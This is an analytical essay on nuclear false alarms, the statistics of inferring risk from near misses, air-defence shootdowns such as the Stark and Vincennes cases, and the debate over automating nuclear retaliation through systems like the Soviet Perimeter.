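The case that passes the test most easily has the weakest evidence. The two may be connected, because people tend to leave out complications when they retell a story, including the other officers and procedures that might have stopped the weapon.

### Why survival is weak evidence

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, but that overall record sets only a loose limit on the risk.

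Suppose that each alarm independently has the same chance *p* of leading to catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* alarms without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest *p* that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

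Five false alarms stand out in the public record: those of 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. With *n* = 5, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/5, or 60 per cent, but it is a poor approximation for such a small number. The exact bound is 45 per cent. So if these five were the only evidence, the fact that none led to catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of nearly one in two each time.

With *n* = 150, the bound falls to 2 per cent per alarm. If the risk were that high, another 150 alarms would still have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one catastrophe. The real risk could be far lower, because 2 per cent is only an upper bound.

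American officers held nearly 150 conferences about possible threats to North America in the eighteen months from January 1979, so a large *n* is easy to find. But most of those alarms were minor and never came near a decision to launch. Including them lowers the bound on the risk from an average alarm, but provides very little evidence about the risk from a convincing alarm during a crisis. The alarms are also not fully independent. The same faulty chip probably caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, so the second adds less evidence than an unrelated failure would.

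The record also can't show whether the officer or the later safeguards prevented war. Suppose that a false alarm leads to war only if an officer believes it and every later safeguard then fails. The risk is the chance that the officer believes the alarm, multiplied by the chance that the later safeguards fail once the officer has believed it. If the risk is 2 per cent, the officer could believe every false alarm while later safeguards stop 98 per cent of them. Equally, the officer could catch 98 per cent, with no later safeguards to stop the rest. Both cases carry the same risk of war, but removing the officer would make no difference in the first and would be disastrous in the second.

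Counting near misses also introduces a selection effect, because only survivors can count them. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each go through five alarms, with a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe each time. Only about 50 would survive, and historians in all 50 would find no catastrophes in their records. If the chance were 1 per cent, about 950 worlds would survive, and their historians would have exactly the same record. People who would not exist after a catastrophe cannot treat its absence as ordinary evidence that the risk was low.

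People disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. One reply is that survival is still far more likely in the safer set of worlds, so our survival favours the lower risk. The effect also applies fully only to catastrophes that leave nobody to study them. Many people would have survived to study a nuclear torpedo attack that sank an aircraft carrier, or a single missile fired by mistake. The absence of such events since 1945 is therefore better evidence of low risk than the absence of an all-out war.

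Selection also affects which near misses become known. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret until the 1990s, and the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. Almost nothing is public about incidents in China or North Korea. Journalists have more reason to look for an officer who defied a false alarm than for one who believed it and was corrected by a superior. The known cases may therefore understate the number of alarms and exaggerate the importance of individual doubters.

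### Luck or safeguards?

*Too Close for Comfort* (Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known argument that luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear use. The Chatham House report covers 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, including Able Archer and a military standoff between India and Pakistan. It concludes that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than most people had thought, and that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol", prevented it on several occasions. Several of the report's cases fit this description badly. American officers ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980 by following their procedures, and in 1995 the Russian radar operators passed on their warning as instructed.

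Lewis and colleagues' case for worrying does not depend on disobedience, however. They also ask how long human judgement can keep favouring caution, and whether it would do so in every nuclear state. One of them, Benoît Pelopidas, has argued elsewhere that an escape is lucky if the systems meant to control the weapons did not cause it. By this definition, an officer's wise refusal can be luck, because nobody had arranged for that officer to be there or to refuse.

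In 2017, the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed several dozen alleged nuclear close calls. He argued that human prudence and effective safeguards are enough to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and that many famous episodes were never close to nuclear use. On this view, a false alarm that officers catch is evidence that the system works.

Tertrais and Pelopidas agree more than it first appears, since both give people some of the credit, but they differ over whether people would behave the same way next time. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was largely chance, because the brigade's staff officers were spread among the four submarines and he could have sailed on another. The blocked stairway was largely chance too, if Ketov's story is true. But the American Navy forced three of the submarines to the surface in similar conditions, and no captain fired. Shumkov's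 remark suggests one reason, that a captain who fired a nuclear torpedo at nearby ships might kill his own crew. This points to something more dependable than luck, but three cases are very few. With no firings in three cases, the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of firing is still 63 per cent.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, tries to learn more from the record by looking at how close each near miss came to war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss, with heads meaning nuclear war. The coin had come up tails 66 times in a row when he wrote, which by itself reveals little. But if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before landing tails, as he thinks it did in 1962, that is evidence that heads is possible.

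His model is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. Engineers could have seen beforehand that the first two steps were common, and estimated the likelihood of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

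Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year, which would add up to about a 57 per cent chance over an 85-year life. The record of 66 years without a nuclear war is compatible with his figure, but also with much lower ones. The chance of such a record is 52 per cent at 1 per cent a year and 94 per cent at a tenth of that risk, so it is less than twice as likely at the lower risk. The record does make a risk as high as 5 per cent a year unlikely, since the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would then be only about 3 per cent.

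The rest of the evidence has to come from near misses, where Hellman's method is weaker than it was for Concorde. He suggests that, if the reports about B-59 are correct, it is reasonable to estimate a chance of around 25 per cent that Savitsky would have used the torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. But two officers are too few to support an estimate, and the figure doesn't account for the torpedo officer or the need for permission. There is also no record, equivalent to the fires on other aircraft, that shows how often leaders would launch after a false alarm. Hellman proposes using war games and failures of ordinary deterrence, such as the one that preceded the First World War. These would provide some evidence, though players in a war game know that nobody will die. Radchenko doubts that anyone can quantify something that did not happen.

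How far each incident went still helps to narrow the dispute. The American alarms ended before anyone had to advise the president on a launch, and Petrov's apparently went no further than the military command. These cases support Tertrais, at least for false alarms outside a crisis. On B-59, by contrast, a captain who thought that war might have begun had a nuclear weapon on board and no contact with his superiors. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis, about 0.13 per cent of the time since 1955, probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in that period. If that is even roughly right, we can learn very little from hundreds of alarms on ordinary nights about the risk in a month like October 1962.

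## When has waiting cost lives, and when has haste?

Air defence provides better evidence than nuclear false alarms, because nobody can find out what would have happened in a false alarm with a different officer on duty. Air defence crews also have minutes or less to judge an unidentified track on a screen, but investigators can usually establish afterwards what the track was, and people have died both when crews waited and when they fired. During the Iran-Iraq War, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. In May 1987, the crew of USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi jet that then attacked the ship, and 37 sailors died. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

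### The ship that waited

On the evening of 17 May 1987 the American warship Stark was patrolling international waters while an American radar plane tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south. Briefers had told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The rules of engagement already allowed the captain to fire in self-defence, and stated that the United States did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

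The U.S. Navy's declassified investigation (2018) gives a minute-by-minute account. At 21:03, when the jet was 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's combat centre, for permission to radio a warning. The officer replied, "No, wait". At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. At 21:07 the pilot launched an Exocet missile. At about the same time the officer finally spotted the turn, sent for the captain and ordered the warnings. The ship transmitted two at 21:08, as the pilot launched a second missile. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second less than a minute later.

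The crew never fired a weapon. No one was at the weapons control console when the attack began. The technician responsible for the automatic close-in gun had gone to the toilet, and the gun stayed on standby throughout.

"No, wait" was hesitation, but misplaced confidence caused most of the delay. The officer assumed that the jet would fly past and gave little thought to an attack, although the Exocet had a nominal range of 38 miles. Someone who followed the rules promptly would have sent the warning at 43 miles, before the jet came within range. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Iraqi pilot felt sure that the target was inside a zone where Iraq treated all ships as hostile. A radio message from an American warship could have corrected that mistake, if the pilot was listening.

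The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes the Navy's investigation as more authoritative than a parallel one by a House committee, because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved and the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors. But censors have blacked out most of the investigators' opinions, so the public record shows what the officer did much more clearly than why.

Without firing on the jet, the Stark's officers could have radioed its pilot, locked a fire-control radar onto it, armed the decoy launchers or turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire. The rules called for escalating in steps like these, all of which the officers could have reversed if the jet had proved harmless. Delaying these steps lost time without making a mistaken shooting any less likely. American bomber crews did take a reversible step in June 1980, when they started their engines on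 a false warning and then shut them down.

### The ship that fired

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers for tracking and attacking aircraft. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The airliner climbed normally along its assigned airway, which led towards the ship, and transmitted a civilian identification code.

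The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. One operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", and another then picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The second operator's equipment had probably stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Reports of an F-14 spread through the combat centre. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement.

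Rogers did hesitate. He told his headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off at that range because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he expected from a fighter. He fired at about ten miles. The extra minute and a half left him worse informed. The altitude reports that reached him were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although it was still climbing.

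The tapes show the plane climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles struck it. The ship's large screens could not display altitude, but individual consoles could. The senior air-defence officer passed on the false reports without looking at the console directly in front of him, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them". Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, under stress and convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

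The crew also sought confirmation by sending repeated radio warnings, and they treated the silence as a sign of hostility. But they could have expected the same silence from an airliner as from an attacking fighter. Some warnings went out on a military frequency, and the airline pilots were probably too busy with their departure to monitor the civilian distress frequency. A normal airliner also could not detect that a warship had locked a radar onto it.

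Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion and says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected its output. The investigation does not support this. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no such identification to reject. They overlooked or misread accurate altitude data.

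Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last false report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on a ship in combat and not answering. Crowe had at first announced that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crist's view seems more plausible, since Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

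The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner from eighteen miles away, and its captain judged the aircraft no threat after considering its course, its lack of fighter emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recognised it as a regular passenger flight and said they had reported this, but the officer running their combat centre did not remember hearing it. The decision was easier for the Sides, because it was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, the Sides was under Rogers's tactical command, and he did not receive its crew's correct assessment.

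### Did the first disaster cause the second?

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which Crowe summarised as meaning that they "do not have to be shot at before responding". Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the main reasons for Rogers's decision to fire. Rogers was also responsible for two other ships, and had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and making that decision.

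But the older rules had also allowed a captain to fire first in self-defence. The captain of the Sides had the same new rules as Rogers and knew the same history. The memory of the Stark doesn't explain the mistaken identification or the false report that the aircraft was descending. It probably made Rogers less willing to let the aircraft come closer, but he might well have held his fire under the same rules if his crew had given him accurate information.

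Recent experience had also misled the crews. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, so a crew could reasonably expect any aircraft it challenged to be military. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. The figures covered only the aircraft that crews had chosen to challenge, and were little help in recognizing one challenged by mistake.

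If a navy only makes its captains readier to fire, they will less often wait too long but more often fire too soon. Better information can reduce both mistakes. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged and looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens and to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. Nobody was disciplined. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

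### Trained to trust the system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews accepted a machine's mistake, whereas people on the Vincennes had misread accurate data. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* summarises the Patriot incidents.

The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, the aircraft appeared as an anti-radiation missile in one case and a ballistic missile in the other. The Tornado was the one mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

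A British military board of inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short hesitation would therefore probably have saved two lives, even if nobody in the crew had worked out what was wrong. (The American panel's public summary gives no decision times, and its full report is classified.)

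The panel found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach was poorly suited to Iraq, though it would make sense under a heavy missile attack. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The panel estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

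If there were two million such observations and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would produce two false targets alongside the nine real ones. About one in five or six targets would then be friendly. An operator who knew only that the software was almost never wrong about aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

Speed also saved lives. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The panel called this a substantial success, but it still wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Operators would also need better evidence, because the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed "very poorly" and weak links with other radars and headquarters could leave a battery isolated.

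In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter's pilot attacked the battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Critics of launch on warning fear that a country could similarly mistake a false alarm for an attack and respond with nuclear missiles.

### Firing without an answer

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its forces were expecting a counterattack, but the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

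Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, causing a heading error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked to the operator like a target approaching the capital. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade firing without approval, but the operator fired anyway and launched a second missile about 30 seconds later.

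An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. If so, he was under extreme pressure, but the rule existed for cases in which no answer came. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, found Iran's account incomplete. Its experts saw no evidence of a premeditated attack and thought the operator had probably acted alone. But they put much of the blame on the senior officials who left the airspace open.

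This unit had a human in the loop, and its rules required a second person's approval, but neither prevented the launch. The operator was physically able to fire without approval. A coded lock like those on nuclear weapons would have stopped the operator, but it would also leave the unit defenceless against a real cruise missile if the radio link broke.

### When delay is dangerous

| | What was approaching | What the crew believed | Would more delay have helped? |
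|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | A jet about to attack | It would fly past | No |
| USS Vincennes | A climbing airliner | A descending fighter | Only if someone had checked the altitude |
| Patriot battery (Tornado) | A friendly jet | An anti-radiation missile | Probably |
| Flight 752 | A climbing airliner | A cruise missile | Probably, if the operator had waited for approval |

These four cases can't show how often each mistake occurs, because investigators have much less reason to study crews who were right to wait or fire. But they do show that having a person involved doesn't guarantee caution. People introduced the decisive errors on the Vincennes and in Iran, and in Iraq they did not correct an error by the software.

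Waiting did the most harm on the Stark, where the threat was real and near, and only an immediate response could have stopped it. A crew usually can't know whether a threat is real when it has to decide. But planners can often work out in advance how soon a threat would arrive and whether a later response would still be useful, which can help them decide how much delay to build into a system.

Even when a nuclear attack is just as real and just as near, a president who launches on warning does not stop the warheads already in flight, whereas a ship's crew that shoots down an Exocet saves the ship. An early launch saves the silo missiles and might destroy some weapons the enemy has held back, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate later anyway. A mistaken launch would also do far more harm than a mistaken shot from a ship, and it might provoke the attack the president feared.

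Officers in nuclear command also have less relevant experience than air-defence crews, because nobody has had to recognise a real nuclear missile attack. The Vincennes case is therefore a useful warning about how people may interpret evidence when they expect an attack, but the Stark case is a poor guide to what a nuclear power would lose by waiting.

The Stark is a closer comparison for a state whose few nuclear weapons are all in places an enemy can find and destroy, or whose leaders might not survive a first strike.

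## Why automate nuclear retaliation?

A government may want to automate nuclear retaliation if it fears that an enemy's first strike will kill everyone authorized to order it, or that any surviving leader will see no point in giving the order. An enemy that expects either outcome has less reason to fear attacking. A machine that fires back without waiting for a person would restore the threat of retaliation by removing human hesitation. The Soviet Union considered such a machine, but the system it built, Perimeter, apparently left the final decision to a person.

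### The argument against hesitation

A state threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would kill millions of people without bringing anyone back. It might also draw further strikes on the survivors. A leader can therefore make the threat sincerely and still hesitate to carry it out.

Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer from 1964 to 1990, told the American interviewer John Hines in *Cold War Interviews* that he had seen something like this in a 1972 exercise. Planners told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. They then gave him a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was really just an exercise. In the same interview, Danilevich warned that the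 calculations of nuclear war might fail in practice because "you might not find the man who will press that button".

Suppose an attacker estimates a 50% chance that someone able to order retaliation survives, and a 50% chance that this person then gives the order. The chance of retaliation is only 25%. Automation would raise the second probability to nearly 100%, and would also raise the first if the machine is harder to destroy than the leadership.

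The economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up a choice can strengthen a threat. Suppose two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance, for cases where nobody would carry out the threat on purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But a climber who moves closer to the edge makes it more likely that both will die by accident, and the other may give in to end the danger.

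An automated launch system could work in both ways, since it would take away the leader's chance to back down and might also go off by mistake. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that a computer does not factor in the harm of a nuclear war unless people program it to.

### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is a reserve channel for sending a launch order when an attack has destroyed the normal ones. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* and later accounts give roughly this sequence:

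1. **Activation.** In a crisis, or at the first signs of an attack, the supreme commander authorises a command post to retaliate if certain conditions are met. This probably happens together with the preliminary command. In peacetime the authority does not exist.
2. **Evidence of detonations.** Sensors look for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. **Loss of contact.** Equipment checks whether the command post can still communicate with the leadership and the General Staff.
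4. **Transfer of authority.** If explosions have occurred and the lines are dead, the decision falls to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. **Command rockets.** The crew launches rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the authorising codes over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

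The journalist David Hoffman said in an interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009) that the bunker crew consisted of three or four duty officers in a concrete globe outside Moscow. They had a checklist of three questions, which match the first three steps above. If all the answers were yes, they had the power to launch.

The Soviet military tested much of this chain on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the test from interviews with people who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the unlocking codes. The station then ordered a communications rocket to launch from the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka.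 American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first they looked like an ordinary test.

Like the preliminary command, Perimeter lets a leader respond to a doubtful warning without starting a war. A leader who trusts the system also has less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival.

The bunker crew has much less room for doubt. Its members would know that bombs had gone off and that nobody was answering, but perhaps little else. If they followed the checklist promptly, a machine could do the same job. They would make a difference only if they noticed something the sensors could not register, or if they refused.

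### Was there a fully automatic version?

Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, said in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that he and his subordinates had developed a trigger that would launch the command rockets by itself if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Surikov's institute director and a senior party official approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said it "was never realized".

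Korobushin had told the same research team something quite different nine months earlier. In interview notes published by Hines and colleagues, he described a system, already in place, that would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

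Most of the other evidence supports Surikov. Danilevich also remembered the General Staff rejecting the idea because it could "cause accidental nuclear war with unpredictable consequences". In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system (reproduced in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, 2006). He is unlikely to have written this if such a system were already on duty. Podvig concludes from these documents that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, that it lacked support among the leadership, and that the command system never operated in it.

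Blair nevertheless called Perimeter a "doomsday machine", and wrote that it was totally automated apart from a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures". Podvig replied in 2006 that Blair had confused carrying out a launch order with deciding to give one. Missiles may well be able to leave their silos without a local crew once the order arrives, but that doesn't mean a machine decides whether to send it. The distinction is sound and explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle how free the bunker crew was to refuse, which Podvig himself lists as unknown.

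Even less is known about the system today. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be", according to The Moscow Times (2020). Schwartz and Horowitz say only that Perimeter may still be active in some form. No public evidence shows whether a crew still makes the final decision, or whether Russia has added AI to the sensors or the trigger.

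### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists proposed that the United States build an equivalent of the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand". In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was shrinking the time American leaders had to detect a launch, decide what to do and direct a response. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles might leave the president too little time to make a considered decision and send the orders. They wanted an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in a later War on the Rocks article).

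The reaction was mostly hostile. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposed solution as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answered that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The War on the Rocks article called it unfortunate that the public debate had consisted largely of *Terminator* jokes and exasperated tweets.

Warning times may be getting shorter, but a short warning forces a quick decision only on a president who means to fire before the warheads land. A president with submarines at sea can wait. An AI built to launch before the warheads arrive would also have to act on sensor data alone, without the explosions that Perimeter's designers required as proof. A false attack can look convincing, as it did when test data appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

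A better reason for the proposal is the fear of decapitation. A stealthy missile might kill the president without warning, and surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can order them to fire. Faster AI would not save the president, but a system like Perimeter, which waits for signs of nuclear detonations and a loss of contact with leaders, could still retaliate.

### Do automated threats work?

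No state has openly threatened to let a computer start a nuclear war, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments in Britain to study such a threat. In their scenario, it is 2030 and Russia, still led by Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there.

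In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second also read that the automated system was switched on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

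The second study left out the blunt statements about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, to make the contrast less stark. The third study used this milder wording with members of parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to back down | Perceived chance of accidental use |
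|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent of participants still supported crossing it, whichever threat they read about. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. Automation had no significant effect on any of these, possibly because opinions were already near the top or bottom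 of the scale.

According to the theory, automation makes people back down mainly by making the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and that nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily accept a retreat if the threat was unprecedented. These explanations are plausible, and the one about voters was already part of Schwartz and Horowitz's theory. But the study had only 117 participants, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

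A threat gives people a reason to back down only if backing down makes them safer. In the first study, automation raised the perceived risk from crossing the line by 12.3 points, but the perceived risk of a mistaken launch if NATO did not cross the line rose slightly more. On average, then, participants did not think automation made backing down any more worthwhile. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might encourage people to give in. That makes sense if giving in would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the machine off, but participants were not told that it would.

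The experiments also tested an aggressor's threat over territory, while Perimeter and the American proposal are meant for retaliation after a nuclear attack. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether automation would deter a first strike.

### Belief and error

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies by itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* why that would be hard. The government would not share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up personal control, so outsiders would have reason to doubt that they had. And if automated threats work, a state gains by pretending to have the machine without taking the risk of building it. A public test or announcement could help, and a threat may have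 some effect even if enemies don't fully believe it.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although Belyakov had wanted a "notification to the adversary" when the automatic system came on. An article quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," when told about the Soviet device. A system unknown to the head of the CIA could guarantee retaliation, and perhaps reassure Soviet leaders, but it could not deter an American president from attacking.

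If a leader can switch the machine off, an enemy may expect that to happen, so the leader is not really committed to retaliating. But without an off switch, nobody can correct an error. Soviet planners faced this problem with an early design in which the command rockets would launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The leadership could have cancelled a false alarm, but according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the decision on what to deploy took into account the chance that nobody would be able to stop the process.

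The machine would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that the chance of a deliberate first strike is one in 1,000 each year, and that automation halves it. The machine then prevents one war every 2,000 years on average. If a war started by mistake would be equally bad, the machine must start one less often than that to do any good. After *n* years without a failure, the upper bound on the yearly failure rate is about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so the machine would have to run for about 6,000 years without a failure to show that it was reliable enough. Switching it on only in crises would reduce the time in which it could fail, but the whole risk would then fall when false alarms are most dangerous.

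Engineers can't wait 6,000 years, so they estimate the reliability of each part and combine the figures. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Such estimates can go badly wrong when one event defeats several safeguards together. If the system were already active in a crisis, one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might both set off the sensors and cut communications with the leadership. All three of Perimeter's conditions would then be met without an attack. A crew might suspect an accident, but a machine would allow for one only if its designers had thought of it.

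A machine-learning system would add other problems. Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is no real data on nuclear wars to train it on, that its reasoning may be opaque, and that hackers might trigger or disable it. Fixed rules like Perimeter's are at least easier to inspect.

### Who would gain from it?

Automation adds least to the most important threat, that of a devastating nuclear reply, because even a small chance of such a reply can deter an attack. If the harm to an attacker would be 100 times what it could gain, a chance of retaliation just above 1 per cent makes attacking a bad bet. In the earlier example, the chance was still 25 per cent after two doubtful steps. An attacker who is reckless or miscalculates may ignore a 25 per cent chance of destruction, but might ignore a higher one too.

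Automation adds more to a threat's credibility when carrying out the threat would be plainly foolish. Few people would expect Russia to risk its own destruction over an air strike in Estonia, so a device that takes the choice out of Putin's hands would make that threat much easier to believe. The same is true of some defensive threats. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and an automated American guarantee might have eased his doubts. But it would also have meant that an error in Europe could lead to the destruction of New York. If both sides in a crisis automated their threats, neither could back down.

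States can also guarantee retaliation in other ways. After rejecting the automatic trigger, the Soviet General Staff relied on weapons that were hard to destroy, such as mobile missiles and submarines, and on several command centres that could send the order. Danilevich said planners thought a tenth of the original force would cause unacceptable damage. Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend stronger second-strike forces, which they consider the surest protection against automated threats and a way to make automation less tempting for states that fear decapitation.

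Weapons that survive an attack still need someone to order their use. The United States solved this by delegating launch authority to commanders, starting under Eisenhower. Blair considered this an American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". Commanders could launch under conditions similar to Perimeter's, namely signs of nuclear explosions on American soil and no contact with the national leadership. Advocates of automation fear that a commander might hesitate to take pointless revenge, but an attacker couldn't count on that hesitation. A commander could also ask questions that no designer had foreseen.

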